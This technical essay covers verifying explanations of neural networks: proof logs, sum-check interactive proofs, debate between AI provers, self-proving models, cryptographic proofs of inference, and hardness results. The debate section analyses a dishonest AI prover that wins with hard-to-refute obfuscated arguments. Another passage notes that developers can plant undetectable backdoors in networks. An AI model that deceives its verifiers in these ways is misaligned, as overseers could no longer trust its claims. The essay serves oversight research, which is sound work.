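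On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than the others even though their guarantee is stricter. This is probably because the patched values come from images very similar to the original, so the omitted neurons keep nearly their normal values, whereas setting them to zero can move them far from normal. If ε were zero, the patched values would equal the original ones and every circuit would pass, even the empty one. The certified circuits on MNIST grow from 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 23.2 at ε = 0.05. In another experiment, which certified both properties together, the search once returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded. A proof of patching robustness is therefore only as informative as the region that supplies the patched values, and a verifier should ask for a region wide enough that the empty circuit fails.

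### Checking the tool's answer

One forward pass confirms a violation, but for the answer "proved", the verifier has to trust the tool's code or ask for more evidence.

NeuralSAT came fourth in the competition but had 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The organizers usually don't know the correct answers in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. Some benchmarks avoid this problem, for example by hiding violations that standard searches are unlikely to find, or by building networks from logical formulas with known answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The competition recorded no errors for it, but a proof that someone can check without trusting the code would be stronger evidence of correctness.

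Such a proof can be a log of the case splits, with multipliers like those described earlier as the certificate for each final case. For the claim that the output of Bollig's network stays below 1.6 on the region used earlier, the log splits on the sign of x₂. If x₂ ≤ 0, the output equals x₁, which is at most 1. If x₂ ≥ 0, the certificate takes

- 1 times the inequality h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2
- ½ times the inequality x₁ ≤ 1
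- ½ times the inequality x₂ ≤ 1.

Together with output = h₁ + x₂, these give output ≤ 1.5. A violation would need output ≥ 1.6, and adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is impossible.

The program that reads the log, called a *proof checker*, must confirm that the cases cover the whole region, that the linear bounds on each undecided neuron are valid, and that the sums are right. It does not have to choose which neuron to split or look for good multipliers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers then need to verify only this relatively simple program, not the tool itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls direct verification of a mature tool close to infeasible and describes how producing logs led to the first formally certified proof checker for neural networks.

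A checker with a log doesn't have to repeat the search, but it still has to check a certificate for every case. If the tool needed a million cases, and each certificate stored at least one eight-byte multiplier per neuron, the log for a network with 300 ReLU neurons would take up at least about 2.4 gigabytes. The size of the log also depends on its format. For the network with n pairs of identical neurons, a log of case splits needs 2ⁿ final cases, while a proof system that allowed the step "these two neurons are equal" would need only n such steps.

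Researchers have therefore tried to shorten the logs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that remove facts the tool derived during its search but did not need for the final proof, and then remove unnecessary dependencies among the rest. The best algorithm made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut the time to check them by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the tool's running time. At those rates, the 2.4-gigabyte log would shrink to between 0.4 and 1.5 gigabytes. This is a large saving, but a constant-factor reduction cannot offset the doubling of the number of cases with each further undecided neuron.

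In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of cases instead. Their tool proves the claim for a smaller network and separately proves that this network over-approximates the original, so any claim proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. They expect much shorter proofs because the smaller network has fewer neurons.

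Most tools do not have to provide such logs yet, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal. The certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues depend on the results of α,β-CROWN, which had one error in the 2026 competition.

Even a correct log leaves two things for the verifier to check. First, the log proves a statement about exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each operation, so an output very close to the tolerance could fall on the other side in practice. Second, the log is about the combined network that the tool received, so the verifier has to confirm that one half is the original network and the other half is the circuit with the stated ablation. This only requires comparing weights and connections, without any search.

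## Interactive proofs between a strong prover and a weak verifier

A log of case splits is a proof that the verifier reads in full. Unless NP = coNP, some true claims about networks have no short proof of this kind. A verifier who can question the prover can check such claims. In an *interactive proof*, a polynomial-time verifier sends random challenges to a prover with unlimited computing power and then accepts or rejects. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier. If it is false, any prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier.

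In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found such a protocol for counting problems. Adi Shamir extended their technique to prove that IP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs, equals PSPACE (1992). PSPACE contains coNP, Σ2p and every counting question in this subject, so a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the exact number of binary inputs on which a circuit and its network disagree. If that number is zero, the circuit is sufficient on every input, which random sampling cannot establish.

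### The sum-check protocol on a small case

Suppose a network computes "x₁ or x₂" and a proposed circuit computes their XOR. The network and circuit disagree only on (1, 1), so the polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is 1 there and 0 on the other three inputs. The prover claims that the sum of g over all four inputs is 1.

All arithmetic is modulo 17, so 18 counts as 1 and −9 as 8. The polynomial also has values at points that are not inputs, such as (5, 7), where it equals 35, or 1 modulo 17. The protocol works as follows:

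1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X) that should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed sum.
2. The verifier draws a random number, here 5. The claim becomes g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = s₁(5).
3. The prover sends s₂(X), which should equal g(5, X). The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = s₁(5).
4. The verifier draws another random number, here 7, computes g(5, 7) without the prover's help and checks that it equals s₂(7).

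The table shows a run with an honest prover and one with a prover who claims that the circuit and the network never disagree.

| Step | Honest prover, claims 1 | Lying prover, claims 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | X | 1 − 2X |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 1 = 1, passes | 1 − 1 = 0, passes |
| Value at the challenge 5 | 5 | −9 = 8 |
| Second polynomial | 5X | 4 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 5 = 5, passes | 4 + 4 = 8, passes |
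| Value at the challenge 7 | 35 = 1 | 4 |
| Verifier's own value of g(5, 7) | 1, accepts | 1, rejects |

The liar can't send the true first polynomial, X, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. Any other polynomial of degree 1 agrees with X at no more than one of the 17 possible challenges. For 1 − 2X that challenge is 6. If the verifier happened to draw it, the false claim would turn into a true one, and the liar could answer honestly from then on. The same can happen in the second round, so a lie succeeds with probability at most 2/17, or about 0.118. (The best strategy achieves 33/289, about 0.114.)

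For a polynomial in n variables with degree at most d in each, the bound is dn/p, where p is the prime used as the modulus. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives this bound and a total message length of n(d + 1) numbers. With p near 2⁶¹, the bound in the example falls below 10⁻¹⁸. The prime must also exceed the number of inputs, because a count of 17, for example, equals 0 modulo 17.

The verifier must draw each challenge after the prover has sent the polynomial that the challenge tests. A prover who knew in advance that the first challenge would be 6 could make the verifier accept the false claim every time.

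### Turning a network into a polynomial

For binary values, "not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is xy, "x or y" is x + y − xy, and XOR is x + y − 2xy. Subtracting XOR from "or" leaves xy, the polynomial in the example. If a network's output F and a circuit's output C are always 0 or 1, then (F − C)² is 1 exactly where they differ.

A network whose weights and activations have a fixed number of bits can be written as a large Boolean circuit, because adders, multipliers and ReLUs can all be built from logic gates. Writing each gate as a polynomial and substituting one into the next gives a polynomial for the whole circuit, but its degree can double with each layer of gates. After 40 layers the degree could exceed 10¹², and the prover's messages would be about that long.

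The remedy is to give every gate a variable of its own. For a gate c that should equal "a and b", the polynomial

1 − c − ab + 2abc

is 1 if c has the right value and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying these polynomials for all gates, together with (F − C)², gives one polynomial to sum over all settings of the inputs and gates. For each input, only one setting of the gates is right everywhere, so the sum still counts the disagreements.

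Suppose a network and its circuit together have 3 million gates, very roughly what 10,000 eight-bit weights need. The protocol then takes about 3 million short rounds. Each gate adds at most 3 to the total degree, so with p near 2⁶¹ the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most about 4 × 10⁻¹². The verifier's work is proportional to the number of gates, regardless of how many inputs the prover sums over.

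Claims that alternate "there is" and "for every", such as the claim that no smaller circuit works, also have protocols of this kind. Shamir's proof handles "for every" with products instead of sums and adds steps that keep the degree of the polynomials low.

### Costs that remain

The honest prover may need exponential time. In the example, the prover starts with a table of the four values of g, which are 0, 0, 0 and 1. After the challenge 5, the prover combines the two halves into (1 − 5) · (0, 0) + 5 · (0, 1) = (0, 5), and the challenge 7 reduces this to 1. Each round halves the table, so the total work is about twice the table's initial size, which grows exponentially with the number of variables.

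Interaction makes the count easy to check but no easier to find. The prover starts by claiming the exact count, which is #P-complete to compute, so no efficient prover can work for every network unless #P-complete counting problems can be solved efficiently.

Sum-check reduces a claim to a smaller one, which still has to be checked (*zkLLMPoT*). So the verifier also has to evaluate the polynomial at the last random point, which means reading the whole network. If the network has billions of weights, this may be too much for a weak verifier.

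The alternative is a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the weights that the prover publishes in advance. The prover can later reveal the value the verifier needs at a random point and prove that it matches the fingerprint. The verifier must trust that the fingerprint belongs to the right network. Security is also weaker, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find other weights with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers use *argument* instead of "proof" for a protocol that is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

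Interactive proofs with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier exist only for problems in PSPACE, and some problems about networks are harder than that. Deciding whether a transformer rejects every text of any length is EXPSPACE-complete, so it has no such proof, because EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE. If the context length is limited to roughly the model's size, the problem is in coNP and has such a proof.

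### Provers that run in polynomial time

The prover needs much less computation if the claim takes only polynomial time to check. For such claims, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced *doubly efficient* interactive proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than running the computation itself. A natural use would be estimating a circuit's average score on sampled inputs, which takes about 37,000 forward passes for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The prover would run the passes, and the verifier would only draw the inputs and check the proof.

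The verifier's savings depend on how much memory the computation uses. In the best general result with a single prover, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, the verifier's running time grows with the square of that memory. For a language model that uses billions of bits, the square exceeds 10¹⁸, so protocols designed for neural networks instead exploit the regular structure of the layers.

Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali found arguments with very fast verifiers for every problem in NP. With such an argument, a prover could commit to a verification tool's log of a million cases and prove that it would pass the proof checker, without the verifier having to read it. The prover would still have to produce the log.

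Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff (2021) similarly asked whether a verifier in machine learning can check a learner's result with less effort than repeating the learning. The prover supplies a model, and the verifier must decide whether the model's error is close to the lowest possible within a given class of models.

Verification is easy if some model in the class makes no errors. The verifier tests the supplied model on random examples. According to *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024), it needs around 1/ε² examples for an error of ε, regardless of input length. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 examples.

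If every model in the class makes some errors, the verifier also needs to know how accurate the best one is. Checking this requires ruling out better models that nobody has proposed, just as checking that a circuit is the smallest requires ruling out smaller ones. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols in which a verifier with a prover's help needs fewer resources than a learner working alone. These protocols concern a model's accuracy rather than how it works inside, but the search for a circuit has the same structure, with circuits as the class.

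### Debate between two provers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They also proved that a polynomial-time verifier who hears two competing provers with unlimited computing power can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

Debates about circuits can be very short. Suppose prover A claims that a circuit of ten neurons matches the network on every binary input and that no smaller circuit does. Prover B can attack the claim in two ways:

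- B names an input on which the circuit fails.
- B names a smaller circuit, and A must answer with an input on which that circuit fails.

In either case, the verifier needs only two forward passes on the named input to decide who is right. A can always win if the claim is true, and B can always win if it is false. For the network with 20 inputs and 30 hidden neurons, the naive check of the same claim takes up to 24 trillion passes.

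Longer computations need more rounds. A states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the computation, B picks the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat this until a single step remains for the verifier to check. A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds.

Debate also works when part of the computation is a black box, such as a person's judgement or a model that the verifier can only query. Sum-check does not, because its last step needs the value at a point like (5, 7), which is not a valid input to the black box. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may query an arbitrary black box.

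The provers in the 2018 result may need exponential time, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, A writes out every step of a computation, B points to one step as a mistake, and the verifier checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the provers take O(T log T) time. The verifier makes a constant number of black-box queries, and its running time grows only with log T and the length of a single query.

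To apply this to a sampled faithfulness score, A would publish the score on each of 18,445 inputs and the running total. If B disputed one score, the verifier would check it with two passes instead of about 37,000.

A second version covers random black boxes, such as human raters who disagree with one another. The computation must be stable, meaning that if every rater's probability of saying "yes" shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The number of judgements then doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but the constants are large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized a version with different constants in a proof assistant.

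These results apply only to computations that someone could write out step by step in polynomial length. The claim that a circuit matches its network on every input usually has no step-by-step record that short. In the debate about ten neurons, a dishonest A could propose a circuit that fails on one well-hidden input. B would be right to object but could lose by running out of time to find that input. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the general form of this difficulty as the *obfuscated argument problem*, in which a dishonest prover quickly produces an argument that would take an honest one exponential time to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol aimed at this problem.

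Debate also assumes that the two provers are equally able and that one of them is honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and return to a single prover in *How to Avoid Debate*. No such protocol can handle every computation that queries a black box, so they require either that the black box is a low-degree polynomial or that the computation is *robust*, meaning its output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for robust computations, the verifier makes on the order of 1/ε queries.

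Whether a claim about a circuit is robust depends on its form. The claim that a circuit agrees with the network on at least 90% of a list of prompts is robust if the true figure is 95%, because changing a few answers leaves it true. The claim that the search algorithm ACDC returns a particular circuit is not robust, because one wrong test result would change which edges ACDC keeps. Debate still works for this claim, because B names one of the 32,000 tests and the verifier reruns it.

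### Models trained to prove their answers

A prover can be a trained model instead of a hand-written algorithm. Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum proposed *self-proving models*, which learn to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier in an interactive proof. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantees as asymmetric. The verifier has the usual protection against false claims, no matter how well or badly training went, but the model only has to succeed in proving true claims on average over some distribution of questions.

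This suits explanations of networks, where a verifier can tolerate a prover that sometimes fails but not one that proves falsehoods. A failed proof, like a time-out in a verification tool, leaves the claim undecided. Even after training, however, the model must still produce the right polynomial to pass the first check in the sum-check protocol, and that polynomial contains a sum over all the remaining inputs.

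Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues had already used a proof system for explanations in 2022. Their classifiers rely on a *Merlin–Arthur* protocol, in which the prover sends a message and the verifier uses randomness to check it.

### Proofs that one forward pass was correct

Cryptographers have also built protocols that prove a much narrower claim, that a network with committed weights gave a particular output on a particular prompt. Such a proof gives no evidence about other inputs or about which components produced the output. A verifier who has the weights and the hardware can check the same claim with one forward pass, so the proofs are meant for users of hosted models, who have neither. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the risks to such users, including that a provider may serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises.

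The prover first replaces the network with a version that uses only integers. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes how the proof then moves backwards through the layers. The verifier starts with a claim about the output layer, and each run of sum-check turns it into a claim about the layer before, until the claim is about the known input. Sum-check suits matrix multiplication because every entry of a matrix product is a sum. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each run takes 12 rounds, since 2¹² = 4,096. Functions such as softmax are awkward to write as polynomials, so the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table. In practice the prover usually derives the verifier's challenges by hashing the earlier messages, so the verifier doesn't have to send them.

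Numbers larger than the prime wrap around, as in the example modulo 17. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime slightly above 2.1 billion, and a single sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can already reach 2²⁹, about 537 million. The system therefore needs a proven bound for every quantity, or a prover could change the computation and still pass verification.

The time these systems take has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per token for one general-purpose system on a model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares an earlier specialized system, zkLLM, with Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, both from 2026.

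| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time on one GPU | Size of proof | Time relative to ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s | under 200 kB | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 41–50 times |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per prompt | 72–94 times |

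The GPUs differ, and so do the baselines in the last column. Solberg compares Sable with its own integer engine. The FlashProve figures, from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), are relative to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The factor of 94 was measured under the heaviest load. The factor for Sable also varies with the model, from 17 to 68 on two Qwen3 models.

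A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only the token that follows a 1,024-token window, as Solberg points out. Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal those of a closed model.

Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, which can differ from the original model's output. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 gives a different most likely next token than the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text collection. FlashProve's proof also assumes deterministic decoding, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), so a reply generated with random sampling may differ from what the proof covers.

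Checking a proof can take longer than repeating the computation. Sable's verifier takes about 19 seconds on one processor core, while its engine generates the same reply in about 2 seconds on a GPU. Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds. But the verifier needs neither a GPU nor a copy of the weights.

The same methods could in principle prove the result of an ablated run, since ablation only replaces some of the values that a layer receives. A company could then prove a circuit's score on a model whose weights it keeps secret. At 50 times the computation of ordinary inference, proving the 37,000 passes needed for a score accurate to 0.01 would take as much computation as about 1.8 million forward passes, and would still prove the score only on the sampled inputs.

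## Whether worst-case hardness applies to trained networks

An interactive proof can make a hard claim easy to check, but the prover still has to do the hard part. If widely accepted conjectures hold, no fast algorithm finds the smallest sufficient circuit in every network, and none verifies every network exactly. One could conclude that interpretability cannot scale to large models. That argument has three premises:

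- The hardness theorems concern networks with arbitrary weights.
- Trained networks are among the hard cases.
- Approximate answers, or answers that are right only for typical networks, would not be enough.

### From all networks to trained ones

The hardness theorems concern networks with arbitrary weights, and their proofs rely on networks whose weights encode a graph or a formula. The networks people train are a small part of all possible networks, and the problems may be easier on them. SAT, for example, is NP-complete, but a simple algorithm solves it in polynomial time if no clause has more than two variables.

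The theorems also give no lower bound for any single network. The question "can 20 attention heads of GPT-2 reproduce its output on this prompt?" has one answer, and a program that prints that answer is fast. Complexity classes describe how running time grows over infinitely many instances, so applying the theorems to trained networks requires evidence that the problem becomes hard across trained networks as they grow, and the available evidence is indirect.

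### The success of satisfiability solvers

Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) point out in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). They guess values for variables, and whenever the guesses lead to a contradiction, they add a clause that rules out the combination responsible.

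When a formula has no satisfying assignment, the solver's run amounts to a proof by *resolution*, a rule that combines, for example, (a or b) and (not a or c) into (b or c). A solver can therefore be fast on such a formula only if the formula has a short resolution proof, and even then finding one is NP-hard in general. Researchers have suggested several properties that might make industrial formulas easy, but Singh and colleagues find that none of them explains the solvers' speed.

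| Suggested explanation | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The ratio of clauses to variables is far from the value at which random formulas are hardest | It hardly predicts how hard industrial formulas are |
| The graph that links variables to clauses is narrow | Solvers easily handle many formulas with wide graphs |
| A few variables control the rest (a small *backdoor*) | Industrial formulas often have large backdoors |
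| Some variables have the same value in every solution (a *backbone*) | This does not explain how the solver finds those values |
| The variables form loosely connected communities | Strong counterexamples exist |

Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, gave counterexamples to the idea that community structure makes SAT easy. They proved that SAT stays NP-hard for formulas with strong community structure, and that some random formulas of this kind almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

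Singh and colleagues proposed the *proofdoor*, which splits a formula into chunks and passes a summary of what the earlier chunks imply on to the next one. They proved that a formula has a resolution proof of polynomial length if the summaries are short, the chunks are narrow and each clause in a summary depends on few clauses of the previous one. Formulas about whether x + y can ever differ from y + x in floating-point arithmetic meet these conditions. But with n variables, n chunks, n clauses per summary, and log₂ n for both the width and the number of dependencies, the bound on proof length grows like n^6.2. It exceeds 10¹⁸ for 1,000 variables, so it cannot by itself explain why real solvers are fast.

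The solvers' record shows that NP-completeness does not make a problem hopeless in practice. Nobody can fully explain that record, so it's hard to predict whether it would extend to trained networks. Checking that a circuit matches its network resembles the addition example, since both tasks are to determine whether two similar computations can ever differ, and a network's layers divide the work into natural chunks. However, engineers design hardware and software in modules, while nobody designs the weights of a trained network, so the summaries between layers might be enormous.

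### Networks that are easy to verify

Developers can also influence how hard a network is to verify. Most of the difficulty comes from neurons that can be either active or inactive within the input region. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a training method by Xiao and colleagues that encourages each neuron to stay either active or inactive throughout the region. A network with seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons has up to 2¹⁷⁵⁰ (about 10⁵²⁷) patterns of active and inactive neurons. If training left only 20 neurons that could switch, a tool would have to consider at most about a million patterns.

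Networks of that size form one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. Its designers trained the same architecture on three image datasets in three ways, two of which aim to make the network robust and easier to verify. They chose a short time limit because verifying a single claim can otherwise take days. Such training does not remove every hard case. The winning tool of the 2026 competition timed out on 5% of the claims about the six classifiers that researchers had trained for easy verification.

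Networks can also be built from logic gates instead of ReLU neurons. Petersen and colleagues trained such networks, and Kresse and colleagues noted that SAT solvers can verify them more efficiently. A gate with two inputs translates into at most four clauses, one for each row of its truth table, while an ordinary network with 8-bit numbers needs very roughly a thousand clauses per weight.

These methods make it easier to prove claims about a region of inputs, but they may not make circuits easier to find. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard even for a single input, which determines whether each neuron in the intact network is active. The difficulty comes from the number of possible ablations, and a neuron that keeps its sign under small changes to the input can still change sign when other neurons are ablated.

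A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports that tools can now handle networks with millions of parameters, and it proposes a set of measurable quantities, called a *difficulty profile*, that describes how hard each instance is. Measuring such quantities on ordinary trained networks of increasing size would be a more direct test of whether worst-case hardness applies to them than any theorem about arbitrary weights.

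### Adding random noise to the weights

Hard instances might depend on coincidences that training rarely produces. In the subset-sum network, for example, three neurons can be removed together without changing the output because 4 − 6 + 2 = 0. If random noise changed the 4 to 4.01, removing them would change the output by 0.01.

*Smoothed analysis* is one way to test whether worst-case hardness applies to trained networks. An adversary picks an instance, random noise shifts its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case. If noise had the same effect on exact verification, the hardness theorems would matter much less.

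As mentioned earlier, Soltanalian argues in a July 2026 preprint that it does not. The proof uses a network with four ReLU neurons for each of a formula's m clauses, plus one extra neuron for technical reasons. When every input lies between 0 and 1, the largest output is

(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. With 1,000 clauses, a satisfiable formula gives 333.3. If every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, the largest output is at most 300. Johan Håstad's work on approximation implies that telling these two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard. The verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 316.7, so the right answer holds by a margin of at least 16.7 in both cases.

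The noise shifts each of the network's roughly 14,000 weights and biases by about 0.0005. Even if all these shifts pushed the output in the same direction, the output would typically move by only about 9. Soltanalian proves that, for m clauses, the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is below 10⁻⁵⁴ when m is 1,000. A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks could therefore solve the original NP-hard problem quickly.

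Soltanalian tested the bound on networks of increasing size. When the margin grew with the network, the noise level that the bound could tolerate half of the time stayed at about 0.001, because the larger margin offset the larger total effect of the noise. In networks with a fixed margin, that level fell from about 0.001 to 0.000008 as the networks became 128 times larger. So only some hard instances are fragile.

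The preprint has a single author, who acknowledges using language models substantially to explore proofs, design experiments and draft the text. It is unreviewed, so the result is provisional. Even if the result is correct, the original networks encode formulas that an adversary picked, while ordinary training fits weights to data. Soltanalian says the theorem does not show that the problem is hard for typical trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms for networks with few inputs, few undecided neurons, or large margins that result from training.

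Some trained networks may be hard to check by design. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a malicious developer can plant flaws in a network that no efficient test detects.

No one has proved how hard it is to find circuits in typical trained networks or to check explanations of them. A proof would require a precise mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which depend on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm. Theorists don't have such a description for the networks people use.

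### Answers that are usually or approximately right

A method that works on most networks would be enough for many purposes. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out algorithms that are always fast and wrong on only a small number of instances, but "small" here means at most polynomially many among the inputs of each length, so their result does not rule out a method that works on most networks. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) explains that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem can keep its errors within that limit.

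The theorem rules out algorithms that make at most n³ errors at every input length n, which is a billion errors for inputs of 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, such inputs, so an algorithm that errs on one in a billion of them makes about 10²⁹² errors, and the theorem does not rule it out. Later results rule out algorithms that make more errors, under other conjectures, but the number of errors they cover is still a vanishing fraction of all inputs.

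The same limits apply to algorithms that are never wrong but sometimes answer "don't know", such as a verification tool with a polynomial time limit. Such a tool must answer "don't know" on more than polynomially many instances, but it could still succeed on nearly all instances.

Error counts also depend on how the inputs are written. Suppose that every 30-bit instance of an NP-complete problem must be followed by 902 ones, and that every other string of 932 bits is a "no" instance. A program that always answers "no" is then wrong on at most about a billion of the 2⁹³² strings. This is a tiny fraction, but it could include every instance anyone cares about. Similarly, an algorithm's success rate over all possible networks, whether high or low, would be uninformative about its success on trained ones.

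Whether approximate answers are enough also depends on the claim. A circuit that agrees with the network on 99% of prompts can be enough for a researcher who wants to know which components usually matter, but not for a verifier who needs to exclude rare failures. Small errors in an explanation's parts can also compound when the parts are combined.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, studied how many labelled examples a verifier needs to be certain that a learned function equals the intended one. For Boolean circuits made of threshold gates, which fire when a weighted sum is large enough, one gate more than necessary can make this number exponential in the number of input bits. The spare gate can fire on exactly one input and change the output there, so the verifier has to test every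 input to rule this out. With 30 input bits, that takes more than a billion examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved a similar result for transformers.

They also found that the number stays exponential if the verifier tolerates polynomially many mistakes. If the verifier instead tolerates a constant fraction of mistakes, a random sample is enough, but the guarantee is much weaker, since a failure rate of 0.1% on 100-bit inputs amounts to about 10²⁷ failures. These results concern a verifier that sees only examples, and one that can also read the weights may be able to use their structure.

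### The value of known structure

The digit classifier in a single-author preprint by Simas shows how much structure can help. On the held-out images, 11 of its 16 image blocks are enough, and five different sets of 11 work. But covering all 4¹⁶ possible inputs takes 15 blocks, and only one set of 15 works.

The classifier is a decision tree with 121 leaves, and each leaf allows certain values for each block. If two leaves make different predictions and their allowed values overlap in every block except block 5, then there are two images that differ only in block 5 and get different predictions, so the classifier needs block 5. If no such pair of leaves exists for a block, the classifier doesn't need that block.

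There are 7,260 pairs of leaves, so checking all 16 blocks takes at most about 1.7 million comparisons of allowed values. No further checks are needed because, when every combination of values is possible, the individually necessary blocks are always sufficient together. Only block 13 can be dropped. The 11-block set that Simas selected omits four blocks that are needed when all inputs are allowed, and for each of them the comparison gives a pair of images that proves the need. Some of these images do not look like plausible handwriting, so the 11-block set might still be adequate if the classifier only receives realistic digits.

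Other kinds of structure can reduce the computation in a similar way. If reordering a model's inputs never changes its output, the output depends only on how many inputs have each value. With 20 binary inputs, there are 21 cases to consider instead of 1,048,576.

The tree is a small model that classifies only 76.7% of held-out images correctly, and its structure was visible from the start. In a ReLU network, the regions where the network is linear correspond to the leaves. A network with 16 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons can have about 1.65 × 10¹⁸ such regions, so the same comparison would be infeasible. Simas's figures also exclude the work of discovering the structure and confirming that it exists, which may be most of the work for trained networks.

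### Choosing easier questions

Adolfi and colleagues see their theorems as a guide to which restrictions and relaxations make a question tractable, and do not conclude from them that interpretability cannot scale. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits, for example, does not make it tractable, but relaxing the goal to a quasi-minimal circuit does.

They also suggest speeding up ACDC by replacing its one-at-a-time tests with a binary search. For the smallest GPT-2, this would take about 15 tests on 100 prompts each, or about 1,500 ablated passes instead of 3.2 million. The circuit would still be quasi-minimal, though possibly much larger.

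Restricting the type of network can also make problems easier. Froese and colleagues studied the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. Computing it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. But for *input-convex* networks, whose output is a convex function of the input, it takes polynomial time if the size of an input change is measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the individual inputs.

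Adolfi and colleagues suggest two further directions that they did not explore. One is to search over units larger than neurons, such as a layer that works like a lookup table, which uses an input pattern as a key to retrieve stored content. The search would then have fewer parts to combine, but someone would first have to show that the layer works this way. The other is to use experiments and mathematics to look for structure in learned weights that distinguishes easy networks from hard ones.
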